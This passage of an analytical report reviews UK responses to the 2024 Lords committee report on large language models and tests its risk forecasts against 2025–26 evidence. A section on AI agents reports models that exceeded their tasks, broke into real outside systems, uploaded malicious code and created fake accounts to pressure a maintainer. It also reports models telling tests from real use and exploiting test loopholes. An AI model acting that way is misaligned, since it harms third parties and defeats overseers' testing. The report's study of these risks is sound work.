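| Information Commissioner's Office and the science department | Explain how data protection law applies to LLMs, including people's rights once a model has been trained on their data |
| Health department and NHS bodies | Put lasting data protection terms into licences |
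| Education and science departments, with industry | Expand retraining for workers whom AI affects |

The request for a risk register was not entirely new, since the science department already planned to publish one in 2024, according to a note on McLean's transcript.

The proposal for mandatory tests was the most demanding. Several leading developers had agreed to give the government early access to their models, but the committee thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary agreements in the long term. A company's leadership could change overnight, as had recently happened at OpenAI, and the government had no testing agreements with Chinese firms. The government also lacked clear powers to act if a company released a dangerous model anyway. The committee therefore wanted developers to share their test results and the government to be able to suspend a release, recall a product or order websites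 to remove a model.

The committee left the contents of the tests to the AI Security Institute. Computing power, cost and size could all help to decide which models to test, but the committee thought capability was probably the best measure and the hardest to use. It did not propose a pass mark. Koshiyama had told the November hearing that people usually agree quite easily on what to measure, but that deciding how much risk is acceptable is difficult.

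## How the government and Parliament answered the Lords report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on 2 February 2024. Ministers replied that spring, the committee's chair exchanged letters with them, and peers debated the report in November, after a change of government. Both governments put money and staff into studying AI risk. But the committee's most specific requests, for a public risk register, a set of warning indicators and mandatory safety tests, were still unmet in late 2026.

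### The reaction in February 2024

Most of the early coverage was about economic opportunity. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a summary for technology lawyers, began with the complaint that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety. ITPro's headline, *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*, was blunter than anything in the committee's conclusions. Tech Monitor reported that the criticism had surprised industry observers, who considered the UK relatively hands-off in regulating AI.

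In Verdict's *Is the UK too focused on AI safety*, Laura Petrone of the research company GlobalData welcomed the change of emphasis and said the committee was right to want a business-focused approach. She thought there was already a strong consensus on dealing with immediate risks before "more apocalyptic scenarios", because the immediate risks were affecting businesses and societies now.

Journalists described the report much as its chair, Baroness Stowell, had presented it, so they did not distort it. In her launch statement, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, she warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks" and spoke of a potential "AI goldrush".

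Readers who looked past the headlines could find the report's findings on catastrophic risk. A summary by the industry body techUK, *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, mentions both the lack of agreed warning indicators and the call for mandatory tests. UK Parliament's guide for the public, *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*, says that "a robot apocalypse is not likely" but also that the lack of indicators needs attention "as a priority". Readers who remembered only the reassurance would have had little reason to press ministers about the indicators.

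### What ministers said about the risk register

Michelle Donelan (2024), then the science secretary, sent Stowell the government's response on 17 April. Parliament released it on 2 May as the UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024). Much of the response repeated the wider policy on AI regulation that ministers had published in February.

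Ministers gave a single response to findings and recommendations 23 to 36, which covered most of the committee's work on risk. They said they took catastrophic risks very seriously and described the relevant teams and programmes, but did not accept or reject each of the 14 items individually. It is therefore often unclear whether they rejected a request or did not address it.

The government's main answer was the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the science department that identifies and assesses AI risks and coordinates the response across government. It includes lawyers, economists and machine learning experts as well as policy officials. Departments are still responsible for the risks in their fields, as they are for floods or pandemics. The team also runs an internal AI Risk Register, which ministers described as covering both immediate and catastrophic risks.

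The committee had asked for a published register, ideally aligned with the National Security Risk Assessment. Donelan's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), accepted the suggestion about alignment and was working on it with the Cabinet Office, but did not promise to publish the register. In a letter that February, DSIT (2024) had offered only "targeted consultation" on the register from the spring.

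Consulting selected experts can improve a register, since they may notice errors or omissions. But it does not provide the publicly agreed framework that the committee had said people outside government needed to judge how large the risks were and which should come first. To avoid exposing weaknesses to attackers, officials could have left the most sensitive details out of a published AI register, as they already do with the National Risk Register.

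The department's definition of a catastrophe was also much looser than the committee's. Ministers described catastrophic risks as those that could lead to "widespread and extreme impacts" if nobody mitigated them, and gave no figure for deaths or costs. The committee had used the national scale, on which a catastrophe starts above 1,000 deaths. An official could not tell from the ministers' wording whether an attack that killed 300 people would count.

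### No reply on warning indicators

The committee's most urgent request was for the AI Security Institute to publish its assessment of pathways to a catastrophe and their warning indicators. The government's response mentions neither the pathways nor the indicators.

Ministers instead described the institute's plans to test models. The first stage would cover loss of control, harms to society, and misuse of models for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. The institute had already recruited 30 technical experts. Ministers also expected help from an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

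This work could supply much of the evidence for warning indicators, but it does not set the indicators themselves. A test might show that a model can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks. To turn that result into an indicator, someone has to decide in advance which score would be alarming and what officials would do when a model reached it. Otherwise people can dispute what each new result means after it comes in, when a developer may already be preparing to release the model.

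The government was similarly vague about the request to track open models after release. Ministers promised that any future measures would be "nuanced, targeted" and do as little harm as possible to useful open-source work. They did not say whether or how anyone would track the models.

The government gave more detail about the near-term threats. It was about to consult on a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. It had a taskforce to protect elections and met social media companies regularly, while the Home Office was working with industry on ways to detect and label deepfakes. These measures were relevant, but the committee had asked the government to expand its defences, and the response gives almost no indication of how much they had grown.

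### Binding rules, eventually

Ministers answered the proposal for mandatory safety tests under recommendations 46 to 53. They agreed that voluntary measures would not be enough forever and said some binding measures "will ultimately be required" once understanding of the risks had matured. They promised an update by the end of 2024 on new responsibilities for the developers of the most capable systems.

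The government partly accepted the committee's argument, but its examples of binding measures were transparency and accountability. Ministers did not commit to compulsory testing, and did not discuss the powers the committee wanted alongside it to suspend a release or recall a dangerous model.

Donelan's department said it did not want to rush into the wrong measures. That is a good reason to wait before legislating on a new technology, because a law that fixes the wrong test could burden companies for years without making anyone safer. But ministers never said what a mature understanding would look like. They could have learned this from the assessment of pathways and indicators that the committee had requested, which they had not agreed to publish.

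While the government waited for more evidence, it also depended on developers to provide it. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee soon found that the institute had been unable to examine some developers' models before release. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access. They also said it should be ready to pass new laws if regulators lacked the powers to protect the public, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

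Ministers had also found, in their early work on legal liability, that businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks they could neither understand nor reduce, because those risks arose while another company was training the model. Existing law often made it hard to hold that company to account. The Lords committee had wanted the Law Commission, an independent body that advises on law reform, to review liability. The government said only that it was engaging legal experts.

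### The letters of May 2024

Stowell (2024) replied by letter on the day Parliament released the response. She noted more common ground than she had expected from the government's first comment to the media, which was that it did "not accept" the committee's findings. Her strongest criticism was of the government's record on copyright, which she called "inadequate and deteriorating".

Stowell wrote that the government had allocated about £400 million to the new AI safety institute and given it the prime minister's attention, while its talks on copyright had collapsed. (Donelan's figure for the institute was £100 million.) Stowell also pressed for more competition and for better safeguards against regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

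Stowell welcomed the work on "safety tests for high-risk models" and promised to keep it under review. She did not ask again about the public register, the warning indicators or the power to stop a release. The House of Lords press notice, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, likewise called for more action on copyright and competition.

This probably made it easier for ministers to leave those requests unanswered. A select committee cannot force the government to accept a recommendation, and much of its influence comes from repeating a question until it gets an answer. Donelan's (2024) reply of 16 May followed the order of Stowell's letter and dealt mostly with copyright, competition and university funding.

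She wrote that the institute would consider open-source systems as well as closed ones, and that it had signed an agreement with its American counterpart to develop a common approach to testing. She also stressed that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. The committee had directed most of its requests on catastrophic risk to the institute, which could act on its findings only by persuading ministers or developers.

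### The debate of November 2024

Labour won the general election in July 2024, so a new government answered when the Lords debated the report on 21 November. Hansard's official record, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), shows that most of the debate was about copyright, computing power and economic growth, but several peers returned to catastrophic risk.

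Stowell raised the missing indicators herself when she opened the debate. She said the country needed better early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, and that this mattered more as developers built systems that could act on their own. She was pleased that the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions about a risk register. But she thought the "greatest danger" was failing to seize the opportunities, and wanted any compulsory tests to apply only to the largest and riskiest models.

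Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not sat on the committee, was the most critical of its judgements. He thought that calling the lack of warning signs a matter for "sober consideration" was "putting it very mildly". He was most concerned that people might lose control of AI altogether. The committee had given existential risk seven of its report's 259 paragraphs and hoped that concern about it would decline. Strasburger was unwilling to rely on that hope. He argued that even if the probability was very low, nobody would get a second chance. He quoted Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who compared spending on such risks to buying fire insurance for a house.

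How strong that argument is depends on how large the premium is and whether the spending would reduce the danger, and Strasburger estimated neither. It is still a reasonable objection to the report. The committee had treated the low probability of the danger mainly as a reason not to be distracted by it, but the national risk system exists largely to prepare for events that will probably not happen.

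Lord Knight, who joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but thought the risk still needed a regulatory response. Lord Kamall, who had taken part in the inquiry, gave poor automated decisions in healthcare as a more ordinary example of how people could die. He also asked the minister about mandatory tests.

Lord Griffiths said he had dissented during the inquiry when the committee's specialist adviser urged members to focus on the positive. He recalled conversations with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany was no longer developing one, and then spent decades warning about the dangers of nuclear weapons. Griffiths concluded that legislators were already behind and needed to hear from the people building the technology.

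### The new government's reply

Lord Vallance, the science minister and a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, went further than his predecessors on legislation. He said that, after a consultation, the government would place binding requirements on the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models and give the institute a basis in law. The rules would target the systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today".

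Vallance's answer on testing was harder to reconcile with this. He said that companies were coming to the institute voluntarily and that he thought this model was "the correct one". Another Labour peer, Baroness Healy, understood the planned law as a way to make the existing agreements with developers legally binding. If she was right, the law could have made testing compulsory for some of them, but Vallance did not say whether it would.

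Vallance could cite some progress in publishing results. That week the institute had released a detailed report on its tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Outsiders could now see what a government test involved, although Anthropic had taken part voluntarily.

Vallance said experts disagreed about existential risk. Yann LeCun of Meta considered the fears "preposterously ridiculous", Geoffrey Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a middle way. Vallance did not take a side. He told Strasburger that the Central AI Risk Function would monitor such risks, including, "in the long term", whether AI might cause "autonomous harm". The previous government had also pointed to this team in its answer in April. Vallance did not respond to Stowell's point about early warning.

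### From a promised bill to a cyber security clause

The new law took longer than ministers had suggested. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, had said earlier that November that it would come the following year. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that nobody yet knew their full extent. When the government gave the AI Security Institute its current name that February, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which moved it away from some of the work on social harms that the Lords committee had wanted.

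On 12 October 2026, less than two years after Vallance had called autonomous harm a long-term question, the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*. It proposed to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it. The bill was already before Parliament and dealt with the cyber security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The changes might cover the loss of human control over AI. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident might spread faster than the emergencies that governments usually plan for.

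The same announcement included a plan to examine how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses could eventually provide a history from which to develop warning indicators.

Ministers also had a better answer on cyber defence than in 2024. Two pilots had used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and the government planned to extend the pilots. However, it was still relying on persuasion to deal with dangerous models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

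Later in October the government tabled a new clause to the bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. In principle, that would address the Lords committee's worry about relying on goodwill. But the powers would be much harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Britain, and inspections would not make it possible to recall an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

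A Commons committee immediately began examining these proposals. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a first session at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions about that evidence.

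The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, the inquiry's first report, on 18 November 2026. It concludes that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI, and identifies ten gaps. Several closely match the 2024 requests, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment. The MPs praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

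The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, had reached related conclusions about social harms in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists a lack of transparency, a lack of effective remedies and uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing protections.

| What the Lords committee asked for | Government's answer in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
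|---|---|---|
| A public classification of AI risks and a risk register | An internal register, consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment; no promise to publish | The AI Risk Register remains unpublished |
| An assessment of pathways to catastrophe, with warning indicators | No direct reply; model tests and an international scientific report | The Commons committee finds that the UK still lacks definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds; ministers are considering how to identify and report near misses |
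| Mandatory tests for high-risk models, with powers to stop a release | Binding measures "ultimately"; from November, a promised law for a few developers | No such law in force; testing relies on voluntary access; the clause tabled in October would allow inspections and tests |
| Ways to identify and track models after release | Talks with open-source developers; the institute to consider open systems | The Commons committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among its ten gaps |
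| Reliable methods for finding and reducing social harms | The institute's tests to include societal harms; a fund for work on bias | The institute does not focus on bias; the Joint Committee on Human Rights finds existing protections inadequate |

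## The Lords committee's three-year judgements against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The House of Lords committee made its near-term judgements for the three years to February 2027. Its main forecast had held up to early December 2026, as nobody had linked an LLM to an event on the scale the committee called catastrophic.

The committee's reasons for the forecast have held up less well. It thought a catastrophe improbable partly because LLMs could not carry out long plans, autonomous hacking tools did not exist, and anyone making a biological weapon would still need expertise, materials and facilities. By late 2026 the first two reasons were much weaker, and the third had weakened in part.

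### The International AI Safety Report

Much of the recent evidence comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Governments commissioned the series at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and British ministers cited the series the following spring in their reply to the Lords committee. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute supplied most of the secretariat.

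Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. The countries included China but not the United States. Stuart Russell and John McDermid, who had both given evidence to the Lords committee, were senior advisers. Industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the writers had the final say over the content. They make no policy recommendations, and no government has to agree with their conclusions.

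This edition focuses on risks from the most capable systems. Unlike the first edition, it leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, so it is little help in testing what the committee said about them.

It handles uncertainty differently from the UK's National Risk Register, showing a range of outcomes based on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. It treats three paths for AI progress up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or stop, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could continue at its recent rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research.

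This is closer than a single worst case to the range of scenarios the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted. But a planner needs to know whether "plausible" means 5% or 50%. Forecasts can provide such numbers, although forecasters face the same shortage of evidence that the Government Chief Scientific Adviser described to the peers in 2023.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Ministers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but harm may occur while they wait for conclusive data.

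### What the government predicted in 2023

The Lords committee took its view of LLMs as a "force multiplier" partly from the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a short 2023 paper. The paper draws on intelligence assessments as well as published research, and does not cover military uses.

Unlike the committee, officials published the probability scale behind their words, so readers can check some of their predictions. The committee cited the officials' view that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". On the officials' scale, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, though the word probably reassured more readers than the number would have. The National Risk Register gives its highest likelihood score to any risk with a chance above 25%, but the comparison is inexact because the register scores harmful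 events and this prediction was about a capability.

The table compares several of the predictions with later evidence. Some of that evidence comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which BISI, a British research institute, summarises the international report.

| Prediction for the period to 2025 | Officials' wording | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled attackers will carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | "Almost certainly" (95–100%) | Probably right. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 10% in early 2024 to 50%, and underground markets sell pre-packaged tools |
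| Generative AI will fully automate hacking | "Unlikely" (25–35%) | Probably did not happen by the end of 2025. In early 2026 the evidence was mainly of attackers using AI for assistance |
| AI development will slow down | "Unlikely" (25–35%) | It did not slow down |
| The need for physical supplies will hinder sophisticated physical attacks | "Almost certainly" (95–100%) | Still an obstacle in early 2026, but experts could not say how large |
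| Threats that nobody anticipated will emerge | "Almost certainly" (95–100%) | Right, though it is hard to see how this could have been wrong |

Officials did well overall, especially on the direction of change, but many of their other statements can't be scored. For example, they wrote that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, without defining a large proportion or giving a probability. They also expected political risks to become as significant as digital ones by 2025. Checking that would require a measure of significance that applies to both a disputed election and a ransomware attack.

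Officials' main prediction was that AI would amplify existing risks more than create new ones, and they limited it to about 18 months. The Lords committee made a similar but bolder judgement, covering three years. The difference mattered because the events that fit this prediction least well happened in 2026.

### The four near-term scenarios

**Cyberattacks.** In September 2023 the Lords committee's main witness on hacking had seen almost no direct evidence of AI in the incidents his company handled. Bengio and colleagues have since found that criminals and groups associated with states were using AI tools in real operations. This finding relied on security analyses by AI companies, which can see misuse of their own products but not what attackers do with an open model on their own computers.

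The scenario specifically required attackers to infect more systems in public services or national infrastructure because of LLMs. A model that passes half of a set of beginners' tests makes this more likely but doesn't show that it has happened. To attribute an attack to an LLM, investigators would have to know whether the attackers would have succeeded without one, and the malicious software they leave behind often won't show this.

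Defenders also use these models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* explains that an AI agent that finds security flaws is useful to both sides, so restricting it could slow the people trying to fix them. According to AI Governance Tracker's digest of the findings, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders have gained more. The committee was right about how LLMs would help attackers, but its impact rating of "minor to moderate" remains unconfirmed.

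**Terrorism.** In 2023 the UK government thought that generative AI could help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment, fundraising and planning, but that they would still struggle to obtain physical supplies. The committee's worst case was a rise in attacks "directly attributable" to text written by an LLM. That would be very hard to prove, because attackers have usually seen propaganda from many sources.

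The numbers are also too small for a rise to stand out quickly. The committee's baseline works out at about five deaths a year. If each fatal attack killed five people and attacks happened at random about once a year, three years would bring three attacks on average, but there would still be about an 8% chance of six or more. So even if attacks doubled over the committee's whole period, a statistician could not confidently rule out chance. The lack of a visible increase would also not show that LLMs had made no difference.

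**Synthetic images of child sexual abuse.** This harm had already begun when the committee reported. Officials had also thought it highly likely that criminals' use of generative AI would make such images more frequent and sophisticated. The scenario went further, with so much material that it overwhelmed the police.

Whether that point has come depends on how many cases the police can investigate, how much time they lose working out whether a child in a picture is real, and how many victims they reach too late as a result. A count of images can't show this on its own. For AI-generated content used in crime more broadly, including intimate images made without consent, Bengio and colleagues found that the harm is well documented but that systematic data on its extent and severity are limited. The committee was right to treat the danger as immediate. But most of it comes from image generators,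 so even a large increase would be little evidence about language models.

**Elections.** The general election of July 2024 led to an ordinary change of government, without the long-term dispute over the result's validity that the committee described as the worst case. This doesn't show whether the prediction that people would use AI to fabricate content was right, because fake material can circulate during a campaign without changing many votes or persuading the losers that the election was stolen.

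There is now little doubt that language models can persuade. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. But participants in an experiment are usually certain to read the message, whereas a real campaign has to get people's attention first. One uneventful election is also a small sample for judging a risk that would be greatest when the result was very close.

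The committee also judged that widespread unemployment was not imminent, but warned that automation could remove entry-level jobs. Early evidence fits both statements. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the international report, describes initial signs that overall employment may not be falling, alongside lower demand for junior staff in creative professions.

### Biological weapons and infrastructure

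Lack of expertise has become the least reliable of the obstacles to a biological attack that the committee named. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. This does not prove that a novice could succeed. But in 2023 the companies that advised the committee could point to what their models were unable to do, and by 2025 several of them could no longer do so with confidence.

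Inside Privacy describes substantial uncertainty about how much models add to the real-world risk, because making such a weapon is still difficult in practice. The added risk is hard to measure in a laboratory, since researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. They have to use harmless substitutes or written questions, which leave out some of the steps where real attempts fail.

So the committee's judgement of "not likely" is still defensible for this route, but it now depends more on physical barriers and on companies' safeguards, which are weakest in open models.

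The evidence so far supports the committee's caution about infrastructure. It said in 2024 that it was too early to consider LLMs for systems such as power and water. By 2026, developers had methods that made AI agents fail less often but, according to AI Governance Tracker, still too often for high-stakes uses. This is a reason to keep LLMs out of such systems, but the committee's caution is reassuring only if operators follow it, including when they buy software from suppliers.

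Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, more often than before. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The finding weakens Dame Angela McLean's comparison with drug trials, because a drug does not act differently during a trial. It also supports McDermid's warning to the committee about relying on pre-release tests.

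### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems whose owners had no part in the tests or tasks the agents were carrying out.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had been testing its Claude models' hacking abilities and had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models broke into outside systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies'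 systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

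In the third case, the British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in July with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

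Researchers at the institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when they told it that its target was a real and unrelated person, although it often described the same attack as harmful when they asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. The improvement is hard to interpret because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not do so elsewhere.

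All these cases caused little reported harm and would probably rank at or below the lowest band of the national impact scale. They are still the most important evidence against the committee's analysis, for two reasons.

The committee's four near-term scenarios all depended mainly on people with bad intentions. Here the people in charge were AI developers and government scientists, and the harm came from systems that went beyond what those people had intended. Breaking into a computer used to require a person who meant to do it, so a break-in that nobody intended is difficult to describe as an existing risk made easier and cheaper. Officials were closer in 2023, when they expected unforeseen risks from the "lack of predictability of AI systems", though they did not say what form these might take.

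The other judgement concerns the committee's scenario of a destructive cyber tool. The committee found that no such tool yet existed, citing a study of AI agents by Megan Kinniment and colleagues. By 2026, models had done some of what the committee described, in real systems that they had not been asked to attack. Nobody had demonstrated the rest of the scenario, in which a model improves itself and its effects compound until the damage reaches billions of pounds.

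These incidents meet half of the usual definition of loss of control, because the systems acted against their operators' intentions. The other half, that operators cannot reliably correct or stop a system, is much harder to meet. The international report, published before the incidents, treats loss of control as an uncertain risk. In AI Governance Tracker's summary, it warns that people have less chance to intervene before an autonomous agent's failure causes harm. Australia's three-month wait shows that this problem also affects governments, which cannot contain a breach they have not been told about.

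### Long plans

In 2023 Russell told the Lords committee that LLMs lacked "the ability to construct and execute long-term plans", which a system would probably need to overcome human resistance. This was one of the main technical reasons in the committee's report for regarding existential risk as remote. The most relevant measurements since then come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

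If *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *h* is an agent's horizon, the agent's chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Requiring higher reliability limits the agent to shorter tasks. If *k* were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would reach 80% success only on tasks of less than seven hours.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used a new set of harder tasks and estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours for publicly available models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The Lords committee had cited an earlier study by Megan Kinniment, the paper's lead author, as evidence that autonomous cyber tools did not exist.

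Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a skilled person. The figure measures how difficult the task is, and an agent that succeeds often finishes several times faster. METR chooses tasks that cannot be split into many small, independent ones. A typical long task might be debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault. This requires an agent to pursue a goal over many steps and change its approach when something fails, which is at least part of what Russell meant by planning.

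### How much the task lengths show

The exact horizons are uncertain. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on the November results, METR estimated most of the human completion times in the new set instead of measuring them. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in human times could plausibly change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, that would give a range of about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

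William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) raises a different objection. It recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive, but not the recent part, because models have made their latest gains on tasks that take people well over 30 minutes.

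A larger problem is that METR's main tasks are unusually tidy. Each has clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, and needs little of the background knowledge an employee builds up over years. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor.

Models do much worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

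Other tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Faisal also reports calculations by the writer Ramez Naam, based on internal data from Google and OpenAI. Naam put the time horizon for an 80% success rate on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam found that estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

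The two sets of results are compatible. Russell was talking about planning in the real world, which involves other people and unexpected events, and models are still poor at much of that. Breaking into a computer is more like METR's tasks, because it takes place entirely in software and the attacker can usually tell whether each step has worked. Models' limits in planning therefore offer much less protection against the committee's cyber scenario than against an AI that tries to outmanoeuvre governments over several years.

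The committee also judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade. The first judgement looks likely to hold, with two months left. The second partly depended on models being unable to plan, and within three years they had acquired a substantial part of that ability. That does not make an existential disaster probable by 2034, but the committee's confidence about the later years needs a new justification.

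The committee also saw "a realistic possibility" of sudden leaps in what AI could do. METR has measured very fast progress that has followed a fairly regular trend. Planners can use a regular trend to decide in advance what to do when a model reaches the next doubling, though a trend can break.

### Quiet years and missing indicators

The absence of a catastrophe since 2024 is weak evidence about how likely one was. Suppose one planner had put the chance of a catastrophe over three years at 1%, and another at 10%. The first would have given a 99% probability to no catastrophe, and the second 90%. Someone who initially found them equally credible should now favour the first by only about 52 to 48. It would take decades without a catastrophe to separate the two estimates clearly, and AI would change too much in that time for the comparison to be fair.

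The incidents of 2026 were better evidence about the chance of a serious accident than the two uneventful years before them, because near misses show which safeguards fail and how. But planners can use that evidence only if they hear about the incidents.

The same is true of the warning indicators that the Lords committee wanted. One obvious candidate is how much AI speeds up AI research, since this could keep shortening the time between new models. METR measured this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with access to internal information. According to Newsroom America, the study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of the company's progress.

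Outsiders can see little of the basis for that figure. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had agreed to allow redactions as a condition of the work, and it published a list of what it could and could not discuss. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

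Anthropic's reason for not publishing the details is serious, since publication could cause the acceleration that the indicator is meant to warn of. But withholding the details leaves governments dependent on what companies agree to show them. In 2023, British officials thought it "highly likely", or 80–90% on their scale, that governments would not have full insight into private companies' progress.

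## Artificial intelligence in the UK's national risk registers

British officials have so far publicly treated AI as a long-term trend that makes other emergencies worse. Their scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system appear only in an unpublished register. After AI agents broke into outsiders' computers in the summer of 2026, it became harder to explain why the public register had no entry for such an event.

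### AI in the 2023 and 2025 editions

In the foreword to the 2023 National Risk Register, the UK Government described AI as a technology that was transforming the world and bringing "a number of risks". The Cabinet Office sorted that edition's 89 risks into nine themes, including cyber, state threats, and accidents and systems failures, but none of the risks was about AI.

The 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, so it is not on the risk matrix. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* followed that July. It covers 26 risks, from climate change to fraud, and discusses AI more fully, over four pages.

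Officials did not score the 26 risks because they thought estimates of probability and impact worked less well for problems that are continuous and affect whole systems. Instead, they reviewed published research, asked experts to challenge it, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. Readers can therefore learn how AI might contribute to a cyberattack, but not whether officials consider AI a bigger danger than a flood.

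### The AI entry of July 2025

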